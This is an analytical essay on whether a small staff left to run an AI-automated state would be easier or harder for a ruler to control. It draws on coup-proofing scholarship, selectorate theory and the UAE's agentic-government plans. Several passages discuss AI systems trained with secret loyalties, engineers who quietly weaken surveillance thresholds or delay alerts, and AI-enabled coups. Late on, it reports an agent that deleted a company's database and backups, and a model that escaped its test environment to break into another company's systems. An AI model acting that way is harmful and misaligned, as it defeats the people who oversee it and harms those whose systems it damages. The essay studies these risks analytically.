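# Coup-proofing and the few people left to run an automated state

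## Coup-proofing and the automated state

Coup-proofing is the set of measures a ruler takes to stop the state's own armed forces and officials from removing him. He may fill sensitive posts with relatives, keep a second army to check the first, or pay several agencies to watch both. He needs these ways of managing people because he cannot govern without giving weapons, files and authority to people who might use them against him.

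An automated state, in which AI systems do most administrative, policing and military work, would need far fewer such people. No country is one today, though some governments have announced targets that would move them in that direction. The people a ruler of an automated state had to worry about would be the staff who still build, run, authorise or check the AI systems.

### What counts as a coup

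Much of the modern thinking about coups goes back to Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, in which the plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to end the government's control of the rest. In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), the RAND Corporation analyst James Quinlivan explains that a small group has to seize power quickly, and the rest of the government and the population then have to accept it. That makes a coup more ambitious than an assassination, since killing a ruler does not give the killers his office.

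Most political scientists who count coups now use the definition proposed by Powell and Thyne (2011), according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of coups and of rulers' own power grabs. Under this definition, a coup attempt is any open and unlawful bid by soldiers or other "elites within the state apparatus" to remove the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators or their agents hold power for at least seven days.

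A popular revolt falls outside this definition, even if it brings down the ruler, because the people who carry it out come from outside the state. So does pressure that leaves the ruler in office. In 1959 the Argentine military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign, but Frondizi himself stayed, so Powell and Thyne do not class the event as a coup. A ruler who seizes powers the law denies him, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992 by closing the legislature, carries out what scholars call a self-coup or autocoup. In a self-coup, the executive breaks the law and is not unseated. Coup-proofing does not guard against self-coups and may well make them easier, because guards chosen for their personal loyalty to the ruler will probably follow him past the end of his term.

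Scholars disagree about who can carry out a coup. Samuel Finer, a British political scientist, counted only the armed forces, while others include civilian groups and even mercenaries. Powell and Thyne take a middle position and include any elite who is part of the state apparatus. The choice of definition rarely matters much for conventional military coups. It could matter a good deal in an automated state, where the person best placed to unseat the ruler might be an engineer with no rank, or a contractor's employee who is not part of the state under Powell and Thyne's definition.

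### Quinlivan's five measures

Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states, and half of them succeeded. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power there in November 1970, Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979, and both were still in office when Quinlivan wrote. He compared what the rulers of Syria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia had done to prevent coups and found five things in common.

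The rulers filled the posts from which someone could launch a coup with people who had family, ethnic or religious ties to them, a practice often called ethnic stacking, and applied looser standards of loyalty to everyone else. Quinlivan's arithmetic shows why they could not staff the whole state this way. The Alawites, the religious minority to which Asad belonged, made up 12 per cent of Syrians. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have supplied 13.7 members for every 1,000 people in the country. That is more than enough for peacetime (the United States had slightly more than 2 uniformed police per 1,000) but short of the 20 or so that a force may need to control a population in open conflict. Saddam's own tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, was about 0.1 per cent of Iraqis. On Iraq's age distribution, its men aged 20 to 39 would have come to roughly one for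 every 7,200 people, so few that a ruler in his position had to arm people from outside his tribe.

Automation might lift this constraint. Quinlivan remarks that a small staff may be enough to run a central administration, but that security organisations and military units need large numbers of people. If machines did the policing and much of the fighting, a tribe making up 0.1 per cent of the population might supply everyone the state still needed, provided enough of its members had the skills.

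His second measure is a parallel army, separate from the regular one. It has to be large enough, loyal enough and close enough to the capital to engage disloyal troops before they reach the ruler, but it does not have to be able to win a civil war. It should report to him by some route other than the defence ministry. It also needs heavy weapons, because regular officers will not take a lightly armed militia into account. In Saudi Arabia the National Guard's main garrisons stood between the capital and the regular army, which the government had posted to the country's edges.

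Rulers also set up several security agencies with overlapping duties. Each reports directly to the leadership and watches both the army and the other agencies. Quinlivan compares the result to a market with many sellers and one demanding buyer. The agencies compete to be useful, and none of them is the ruler's only source of information.

As a fourth, less obvious measure, the regimes trained their regular officers well. Quinlivan thinks technical skill makes a coup less likely because a competent officer will conclude that he needs a large force to beat a parallel army. That requires more units, more conspirators and more messages between them, which give others more chances to catch him. This is hard to reconcile with the loyalty-competence trade-off, the claim that rulers settle for less capable subordinates because capable ones are more dangerous. Quinlivan's argument also depends on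 a coup needing many people.

Coup-proofing depends on money. Parallel armies and rival agencies are expensive, their members expect better pay and benefits than ordinary soldiers, and regimes use subsidies to keep whole tribes loyal. Oil revenue let Saudi Arabia and Iraq pay for these measures without relying on domestic taxes.

### Iraq under Saddam Hussein

The Baath Party took power in Baghdad with two coups in July 1968. Three of the five members of its first Revolutionary Command Council came from Tikrit, Saddam's home town. The leadership was embarrassed enough by its reliance on Tikritis that in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that showed their tribe, clan or locality. Saddam still had the party dossiers, which recorded each member's tribal associations, and he used them to put trusted associates in key positions and sideline members he doubted. He later married two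 of his daughters to important officials.

He learned a separate lesson from the security services. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the party's security chief, came close to overthrowing the government despite poor organisation and little political support, largely because the government had no other security chief. The number of agencies grew after that, and one existed to spy on the army. They offered quick promotion and high pay to ambitious people who were not squeamish. Taking part in the regime's crimes tied these people to it further, since anyone known to have done so could not expect to survive changing sides.

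The Republican Guard, Saddam's parallel army, came to need more soldiers than his own circle could provide. At the start of the war with Iran in 1980 it was a single mechanised brigade, heavily Tikriti. By 1986 it had seven brigades. In 1987, fearing defeat, the leadership decided to turn it into an offensive force, and it grew to twenty-eight. Tikrit could not supply enough men for that, so the regime brought in competent officers from the regular army, drafted college students, and screened recruits by other means. After the Gulf War of 1991 Saddam formed a Special Republican Guard from the more reliable men of the surviving divisions, partly to protect himself from the ordinary Republican Guard. A guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma.

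An American-led invasion, not a coup, removed Saddam in 2003. That is decent evidence that his methods did not hinder him from staying in power, but weaker evidence that they kept him there. Quinlivan picked regimes that had already lasted, and he reports other explanations for the decline of Arab coups by 1980, including the falling prestige of officers who kept losing wars and the growing importance of civilian technocrats. Statistical work on larger sets of countries is a better test of cause. But Quinlivan clearly explains the problem that each measure solved, which one needs to know to ask which problems would remain after automation.

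### Who would be left

AI models need upkeep. Judging by how developers run them now, people would still have to do at least seven jobs in an automated state, or would until a ruler trusted machines with those jobs too.

- Someone trains the models, and could build in a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a person other than the declared operator.
- Someone guards the weights, the files that make up a trained model, and could copy them for a rival, who would then have the same workforce as the ruler.
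- Writing and changing the models' instructions is a separate job, and a single edit could alter what every copy reports and to whom.
- The people who supply data, from tax records to camera feeds, could keep a plotter's name off a watch list or put a loyal general's name on it.
- Data-centre operators keep the machines, the power and the network running, and could cut them off on the night it mattered.
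- Officials who authorise force confirm or refuse an order to arrest or to shoot, and could block the ruler's order or approve somebody else's.
- Auditors check the models and the people in all the other jobs, and a dishonest auditor could certify a system that he knew a colleague had altered.

In a small staff one person might hold several of these jobs at once, which is presumably where the danger would be worst.

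Quinlivan argues that an army threatens a ruler by acting against him but he can survive its passivity, while security services can bring him down by doing nothing, because the regime fails if they stop working. This distinction applies well to the seven jobs. Trainers and instruction-writers look more like the army, since they do the worst damage by changing something. Data-centre operators and the officials who authorise force could do theirs by not coming to work. A ruler would want different safeguards against each group, since spotting a forbidden act and compelling a required one are different problems.

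Quinlivan's case for training officers well also looks less secure in an automated state. He expected skilled plotters to recruit widely and so give themselves away. If one person with the right access could do what used to take several brigades, there might be no messages to intercept. Whether anyone would have that much access depends on how the state chooses to divide the work.

### How far governments had got by late 2026

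The most ambitious official plan comes from the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that within two years half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and says the government will assess ministers and directors general on how fast they adopt it. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and brother of the country's president, oversees the project. His role fits Quinlivan's first measure, but ruling families hold so many senior posts in the Emirates that coup-proofing need not be the reason for it.

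Much has been done since then, but most of it has been preparation. In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The same month the government launched four AI agents. According to Dubai Media Office, they cover procurement, tax audit, customer happiness and technical support. In June the government told 50 federal bodies to complete an agentic service launch within 90 days. The third and last phase of that work was "implementation planning", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*, so some of the results were probably plans. Middle East AI News reported that by September the project had finished surveying services and setting priorities and had been cleared to start implementation.

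The working examples come mainly from individual emirates, and the state news agency, WAM, lists several in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences and medical appointments without waiting for a request. Ajman announced in July that it had completed the country's first government transaction to renew a trade licence with agentic AI. Dubai's electricity and water authority reported that it had made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in under 90 days, though the figure is less impressive than it sounds because 13 of the 16 share a payment-reconciliation framework. WAM adds that human oversight stays in place "where required". None of its examples involves police or soldiers. The one closest to the centre of power is an AI platform that Abu Dhabi's Executive Council used in September to analyse proposals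 before a meeting and summarise the discussion.

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared federal platform called FedAI. It also reviewed the rollout of Mira, an assistant for the public that is due in March 2027 and will first cover work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). The target is still 50 per cent, but WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI", a much easier standard to meet than autonomous decision-making. The change in wording may come from translation or loose drafting. WAM gives no figure for the share of operations converted so far, so people outside the government cannot easily tell whether the plan is on schedule.

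Other official targets are vaguer. WAM's *UAE expands AI integration across key sectors in 2026* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi aims for a fully "AI-native" government by 2027 and plans to train 20,000 of the emirate's employees by the end of 2026. At a forum in Moscow in 2025, the Russian minister for digital development said AI could replace half of officials, or perhaps a little over, but he was not describing a programme to replace them.

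So in late 2026 the Emirates are still some distance from a state run by a small remaining staff. The federal government is retraining its workforce and has not announced large staff cuts. But FedAI gives federal bodies a single gateway to AI models, whereas Saddam after 1973 made sure that no single service stood between him and the state. Whoever administers that gateway has a reach that no clerk in a separate ministry had, though a platform for passport renewals is not a secret police. Many of the people involved will also work for companies, and a ruler who chooses officers by family and tribe cannot choose a supplier's engineers that way. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 national and international partners have joined FedAI, and Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services are among nine firms that will train federal staff, according to WAM's *In presence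 of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026).

Suppose a government automated everything except those seven jobs, leaving a few hundred people in place of the thousands of officers, policemen and clerks whom Saddam had to sort by tribe. Would that staff be easier for a ruler to vet and control, or would each member be more dangerous to him than any of the people the machines had replaced?

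## The case that a small staff is easier to control

On this view, a few hundred remaining staff would trouble a ruler much less than the soldiers, policemen and clerks whose work the machines had taken over. He would have fewer people to vet, watch and pay, and anyone who refused an order could not count on a crowd of colleagues for support. Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Writers on AI supply its starting point, mostly as a warning about tyranny, but the steps about staff have to come from older theories of how rulers keep power.

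### Rulers and the people who can refuse

Even dictators need other people's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that armies need soldiers, governments need officials and economies need workers, and that any of these people may refuse. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A leader has to earn such people's allegiance and then keep it. The builders of an AI workforce could instead give it singular loyalty by openly making it obey one leader or small group.

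This could happen without anyone planning a dictatorship. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a military buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers amid rising tension with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The builders train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots carry out his illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues do not think AI systems will be slavishly loyal by default, because they expect pressure to make the systems follow the law. A ruler who already controls the courts and the press would presumably feel less of that pressure.

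*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about police, intelligence services and armies. These forces restrain a government because they might overthrow it, or stand by while someone else did, if it antagonised them too much or did too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits them. Whole organisations or single members can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints. AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not form power bases of their own or defy authority out of personal conviction, so Kulveit and colleagues expect states that prize control to want them.

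Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised the same worry in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that autocracies today can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main fear about fully autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) also lists a military advantage that makes coups less likely among the ways AI could entrench autocrats.

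These writers focus mainly on the people a ruler could do without. Amodei describes a small staff, but he worries about what it could do to everyone else. The small group in Davidson and colleagues' report is usually the one seizing power. When Davidson and colleagues consider a new ruler's helpers, they suggest that he could eventually replace even his closest allies with AI. The claims below about vetting, watching and paying the remaining staff are therefore this section's inferences, not theirs.

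The argument depends on the condition "if successfully controlled". A ruler gains nothing from an army that must obey him if it must also obey whoever rewrites its instructions, or if its builders have made it secretly loyal to someone else. The reply is that the danger now at least comes from a few hundred people whose names he knows, rather than from a hundred thousand.

### Vetting and watching

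If a ruler has 200 investigators and 20,000 people in sensitive posts, each investigator has to cover a hundred people. If automation cuts the posts to 200, he can assign one investigator to each person. He can also be more selective about whom he appoints. Even a tribe as small as Saddam Hussein's might have enough members to fill 200 posts and still let him turn down unreliable relatives.

Longer investigation does not always reveal more, though. The first week of inquiries will probably turn up a man's debts, his foreign relatives and his brother in prison, but even thirty weeks cannot turn up a grievance he will not have until next year. A defender of this view can answer that the ruler does not need to know what the man thinks if he can tie the man's fate to his own. Saddam did this by involving his security officers in the regime's crimes, and it is much easier to compromise 200 people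 thoroughly than 20,000.

Close monitoring can also catch grievances that develop later. In the past this meant hiring watchers, who then had to be watched themselves. Adding agencies, as Saddam did, gives more people secrets to sell. AI systems could read every message and access log that 200 people produce without adding anyone who might betray the ruler. The US National Security Agency followed part of this reasoning when it planned, after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, to automate most of its system administrators' work.

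But the people under surveillance would also run the surveillance, and they could tamper with it. The natural remedy is to ensure that nobody maintains the system that watches him. A staff of 300 could probably manage that, but in a staff of eight each person would do several jobs, and there may be too few people to keep those jobs separate. If so, this part of the case favours a small staff only down to a certain size, and a ruler who kept cutting would eventually lose the control he had gained.

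### The price of a supporter

The argument about pay rests on selectorate theory, which *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out as a mathematical model. In the model, the selectorate, S, is the number of people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. These are the voters in a democracy, or perhaps the officers or party members in an autocracy. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest number of them whose support keeps the leader in power.

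Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the effect of coalition size with a leader who has $1,000 to spend. She could spend it on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each $100 instead, and they will prefer that. If she needs a hundred, she can give each only $10, and they would rather have the public good. A leader with a small coalition can therefore pay each supporter well and has little reason to do much for anyone else.

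A supporter who helps a rival take power may then find that the rival prefers other people. In the model, the supporter's chance of a lasting place under the rival is W/S, the number of places divided by the number of eligible people. If there are ten places and a thousand eligible people, that chance is 1 per cent, so he has good reason to stay loyal.

A stripped-down version of the model shows how much this saves the ruler. Assume that supporters care only about money, that the state has R to spend each year, and that a supporter values next year's dollar at a fraction δ of this year's. If he stays, he gets the ruler's payment every year. If he defects, the most the rival can give him is an equal share of the whole budget, R/W, in the first year, and after that he has a W/S chance of the old payment. Staying is the better choice as long as the ruler pays him at least

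(R/W) × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ × W/S)

a year. With a budget of $1,000, ten supporters and δ at 0.9, the minimum depends heavily on how many people could do the job:

| People who could fill the ten places (S) | Defector's chance of a lasting place (W/S) | Least the ruler must pay each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | $10 |
| 20 | 50% | $18 |
| 12 | 83% | $40 |
| 10 | 100% | $100 |

The top row shows the case for a small staff. The ruler can afford to pay each person $100 but needs to pay only $10, so he has plenty of money left if a rival appears. He probably should not pay them the full $100, because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith warn in a later book, *The Dictator's Handbook*, that supporters who get more than it takes to keep them loyal become independent.

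The bottom row is the best objection to this argument. Automation makes W smaller, but it may make S smaller too. If only ten people in the country can train and run the models, neither the ruler nor a rival can threaten to replace any of them, so the ruler has to pay them everything he has. Reading S as the number of people who could do the work goes beyond the original theory, in which S counts people with a say in who rules, but the same reasoning applies. But a ruler can train more people than he needs, and better AI systems might make the work easy enough for a reasonably bright relative. Whether they would is an empirical question, and it matters because what the ruler must pay rises steeply only when almost nobody is left to replace anyone.

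A second objection is that the rival in the model wants the ruler's job and can bid only with the ruler's budget, whereas a foreign intelligence service has its own budget and doesn't want the job. It might need only one engineer, for one evening, to copy the weights, and it could offer him more than the ruler pays in twenty years. High pay keeps him loyal only if nobody can offer more. The ruler's best response is to make part of the reward something a foreign service cannot match, such as his family's standing at home or protection from prosecution, and to keep his children in the country.

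Selectorate theory implies that a ruler who is visibly trying to do without his staff makes them more expensive to keep. Loyalty is cheap in the top row mostly because supporters expect to keep receiving the money. Suppose the staff have read Davidson and colleagues and think there is a 50% chance that whoever is in charge next year will have given their jobs to a machine. Next year's dollar is then worth about 50 cents to them, and the minimum payment in the top row rises from $10 to $50.

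This probably still overstates the price. The calculation assumes that the rival will win and pay, but a real plotter can pay only if the plot succeeds, and anyone who joins a failed plot can expect prison or worse. If the staff think that the ruler's surveillance will catch four plots in five, even the whole budget may not tempt them. The argument about pay therefore depends in large part on the argument about surveillance, and is no stronger than it.

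### Refusing alone

The last step is how people decide whether to obey. Singh's *Seizing power* studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. It treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best move depends on what he expects others to do, rather than as a battle or a kind of election. Soldiers cannot easily tell whether a coup is succeeding, and choosing the wrong side can be fatal, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. So they try to join whichever side they think the others will join.

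A plotter's main task is to convince the army that he has already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that the generals support them. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotter calls the senior commanders together, tells them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and waits. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others are in on it. Such tactics help explain how tiny forces have won. Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's 1981 coup.

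Refusing an order probably works in much the same way, though applying Singh's account to a staff of engineers is an inference. A soldier who refuses alone gets arrested but may be safe if half the garrison joins him, so his willingness to refuse depends partly on how many others he expects to join. An automated state would have few others to join him. Its machines would also not choose sides based on who seemed likely to win, so a radio announcement would not affect a drone that acts only on authenticated commands.

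Yet small groups usually coordinate more easily than large ones. Ten people who eat lunch together can find out what the others think of the ruler in a way that 100,000 soldiers cannot. Singh found a strong link between the rank of coup-makers and their success, according to a review in Australian Outlook, and the ten people at the top of an automated state would be more like generals than privates. The ruler could keep them apart and would have few conversations to monitor, but engineers need to talk to each other to repair a failing model. On this step, the objection seems at least as strong as the argument.

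Refusal can also work without coordination if the person refusing is hard to replace. Nixon got the Watergate prosecutor dismissed in 1973 because the third official in line agreed to do it after the first two refused. A justice department has many lawyers, but a ruler with only two people who can authorise an arrest has nobody left to ask after two refusals. He could let a machine authorise it instead, which is the situation Davidson and colleagues start from, but he would then rely wholly on the machine.

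The ruler would also need more than machines without ambition. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that a plotter might need only a tenth of the AI systems to be secretly loyal to him, provided the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Those idle systems would have the same effect as Singh's hesitating soldiers, except that the plotter would not have to bluff them. To be safer than Saddam was, the ruler would need systems that actively defended him, and staff who could not tell those systems to stop.

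## The case that a small staff is more dangerous

In *The AI Autocrat* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier accept much of the case for a small staff. AI may let a ruler watch his officials more closely and do without many of them. But the systems that do this need engineers whose work the ruler cannot judge and whom he would struggle to replace, so the engineers can decide what he sees and when.

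### Monitoring and substitution

Under the loyalty-competence trade-off, rulers who put loyalty first get a state that works badly. Gunitsky and Schneier think AI offers two ways out. In the first, which they call monitoring, software watches the officials. It might flag a change in a local official's spending or meetings, without relying on informants who have interests of their own. In the second, substitution, a machine takes over the official's job, so no one is left in the post to betray the ruler.

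Russian television offers an example of AI replacing people. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Channel One, ran on to the set of the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. Two and a half years later Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state network RT, said she liked AI-generated presenters because they need no salary, never ring in the night to cry that they are fed up, and will not have their homes raided by the police. Meduza's *At the margaritas of madness* (2024) reports her remarks. She also said that many of RT's presenters were already artificial.

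But Ovsyannikova was an editor, and an artificial presenter would not have kept her out of the studio. Simonyan also said that RT began with Western neural networks and started developing its own after the invasion. This is less reassuring for a ruler, because RT now needs fewer presenters, whom any viewer can check by turning on the television, and relies more on people who build neural networks. Simonyan presumably cannot check their work at all.

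### The digital praetorians

Gunitsky and Schneier use the term "digital praetorians" for the engineers and data scientists who would build, maintain and retrain a ruler's AI systems. The term refers to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguard, whose soldiers sold the throne to the highest bidder in AD 193. Gunitsky and Schneier assume that these engineers are the ruler's own people, though many autocracies would have to rent their AI from foreign companies.

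Much of the argument depends on the ruler's ignorance. Engineers decide which information is important enough to pass on and in what form. They also decide which threats the system flags, and they can adjust the algorithms that select posts to suppress and people to arrest. A king who knows nothing about strategy can still see that his general has lost a battle. But when a surveillance system misses a plot, it looks to the ruler as if there is no plot until the plot succeeds.

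Tampering could also pass for ordinary maintenance. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, a score above which it flags someone. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains that a low threshold flags harmless people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats, so regimes tend to swing between the two. Suppose a system scores a million people, of whom 100 are plotters. With a low threshold, it catches 90 of the plotters and wrongly flags about 10,000 other people. With a high threshold, it catches 40 and wrongly flags 100. An engineer who raises the threshold takes 50 plotters off the list, but can truthfully tell the ruler that false alarms have fallen by 99 per cent.

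In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary company, sent his men towards Moscow, and Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky and Schneier imagine a later ruler who gets such news from software that sorts intercepted calls, filters camera feeds and compiles regional reports. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could let the alerts arrive a few hours late, or let the recognition system fail when the ruler needed it. In AD 68 the Praetorians brought down Nero in a similar way, by abandoning him for a rival. Quinlivan saw this danger in security services, which can bring down a regime by failing to act.

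However, an engineer who disables the ruler's surveillance still needs someone with an army, like Prigozhin, to seize power. The Praetorians could install an emperor themselves because they were thousands of armed men stationed beside the capital. In a state where machines do the fighting, there might be no one with an army, unless the engineers who maintain the cameras also maintain the drones.

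The ruler can also catch some kinds of tampering without understanding the code. He could have two teams run separate systems on the same intercepted calls and compare when their alerts arrive. If one team's alert reached him at noon and the other's at six, he would have reason to ask why. This requires a second staff, and it fails if the two teams are friendly enough to coordinate their alerts.

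### What Russia paid to keep its programmers

The evidence that engineers are hard to replace comes mainly from Russia. When IT specialists began to flee the country after February 2022, the Kremlin deferred their conscription, gave their firms tax exemptions and subsidised their mortgages rather than threatening them. When Putin ordered a mobilisation seven months later, the government exempted IT workers from that too. Gunitsky and Schneier explain these concessions by arguing that even if an AI system needs only a handful of engineers, a regime cannot know in advance which ones it will need and cannot train new ones quickly, so it has to hold on to the whole pool.

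The concessions show that the Russian government badly wanted to keep these programmers, but not that any of them had power over Putin. Many presumably wrote software for banks and shops, and a government at war and under sanctions had economic reasons to keep them, whatever it thought about surveillance. The programmers threatened to emigrate, and once they had moved to a country like Armenia, they could not delay an alert in Moscow.

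Keeping the whole pool of engineers at home may even solve the ruler's problem, because it gives him plenty of candidates for each sensitive post and so, according to selectorate theory, limits what he must pay for loyalty. But a talented newcomer still needs time to learn a particular system, with its undocumented repairs and odd settings, and the person who knows them best is the one the ruler wants to dismiss. So engineers in general may be replaceable while the three who know the palace's own system are not, at least for a few months, which is long enough for a coup.

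### The people who act on the alerts

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that "seeing is not enforcing" because autocrats still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. The "last mile", a term borrowed from the delivery business, is the step between a system flagging someone and the police arresting them.

Maria Nagawa expects surveillance to solve this problem for the autocrat. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), she writes that officials have long protected democracy by deliberately working slowly, leaking or refusing to cooperate, and that autocrats will use AI to root out such officials unless democracies build legal defences. She may be right about individual officials and Lian about large groups. Software can identify one policeman who keeps losing files, but the ruler needs other policemen to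 punish him, and may not know whom to send if half the station is losing files. Officials under surveillance can also resist together, as they did in China, where local governments began in 2019 to roll back an anti-corruption system called Zero Trust.

Lian's argument fits awkwardly with the claim that a small staff is dangerous, because it implies that the staff will not be small. If arrests still take thousands of policemen, the ruler must guard against his own security forces, as Saddam Hussein did, and against the engineers as well. He could send robots to make the arrests, but he would then depend on whoever maintains them. As automation advances, he relies less on the police and more on the engineers.

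### The guardianship dilemma

In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev built a mathematical model of the problem Saddam faced with his Republican Guard and concluded that a strong enemy makes a coup less attractive. Officers who overthrow the ruler inherit his enemies, so they have to win the war as well as the coup. This contradicts the usual reading of the dilemma, in which a dangerous enemy makes coups more likely because the ruler has to build a strong army to meet it.

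A toy example, much simpler than their model, shows the logic. Say that the ruler's office is worth 100 to the guard, that a coup succeeds half the time, and that staging one costs the guard half its strength. The guard's chance of beating a foreign enemy is its share of their combined strength, and if the enemy wins, the guard gets nothing. The ruler then has to pay at least this much for loyalty:

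| Foreign enemy | Loyal guard's chance of winning the war | Its chance after a successful coup | Least the ruler must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| As strong as the guard | 50% | 33% | 33 |
| Three times as strong | 25% | 14% | 29 |

A coup can happen when the ruler and the guard disagree about the outside threat. A ruler who thinks he faces the enemy in the bottom row offers 29. If the officers know that no attack is coming, they want 50, and they stage a coup he did not expect. McMahon and Slantchev therefore attribute disloyalty to uncertainty about how serious outside threats are, not to the threats themselves.

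The model is about armies, and applying it to engineers is an inference, but the result is bad for the ruler. The people who run his intelligence systems would know more than he does about foreign threats, and that is when he misjudges how much he must pay for loyalty. They might also be able to take over an automated army intact by rewriting its instructions, whereas an army that storms the palace loses men, vehicles and discipline. If a coup does not weaken the guard, the middle two columns of the table become identical and the ruler has to pay 50 in every row, because a common enemy no longer keeps the guard loyal.

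On the other hand, the office may be worth much less than 100 to an engineer. An engineer has a password but lacks the officers who would obey a general after he took the palace. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, previews a model by Zhaotian Luo, Spencer Pantoja and himself in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to take the dictator's place. In the economics of employment, the worst a subordinate can normally do is shirk or steal. Most engineers would fall between these cases, able to hand the office to someone else but not to hold it. If so, the ruler has to look for an engineer working with somebody who has a claim to rule, and he can listen for the conversations they would need to have.

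### Whether the engineers stay necessary

This argument assumes that AI systems will keep needing people to maintain them. Gunitsky claims this only for the foreseeable future, and one prominent AI researcher told him in the summer of 2026 that the systems would soon be fully autonomous.

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from the companies that build the systems. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have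 an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is fast enough that a ruler might reasonably expect the engineers to be gone within a few years. But Claude did that work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The ruler's risk also depends on who still has access, which the share of work done by machines doesn't measure. If machines do 95 per cent of the upkeep of a surveillance system, the person who does the other 5 per cent can still get into it.

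So far, judging the work seems to be the part left to people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues set AI agents to work on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are not many, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) points the same way. It reports that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A ruler would gladly hand the engineering to a machine, but he would still need experts to judge whether it was done properly, because he can't do that himself.

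Research is also different from upkeep, and probably harder. A ruler could stop improving his models once they worked well enough and keep only the people who run them. But plotters would gradually learn what an unchanging model fails to detect, and then somebody would have to retrain it.

Unattended systems also go wrong in stranger ways. The Lawfare essay *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company in April 2026 and deleted the company's database and all its backups. In July, a model escaped its isolated environment during an OpenAI hacking test and broke into another company's systems. People had to work out what had happened and contain it.

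The premise that a ruler still needs some engineers looks sound for 2026, but nobody should be confident that it will hold in 2030. Progress towards full automation would probably weaken the ruler's position at first, because each advance lets him dismiss more engineers and fewer people then know how the system works. His position would improve once he could dismiss the last of them, which Davidson and colleagues think might eventually happen. He would have trouble knowing when he had reached that point, because the engineers are the people best placed to tell him whether he still needs them. He could test it by sending them all home for a month, but an engineer who expected the test could sabotage the system beforehand.

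## The case that control of the AI systems matters more than staffing

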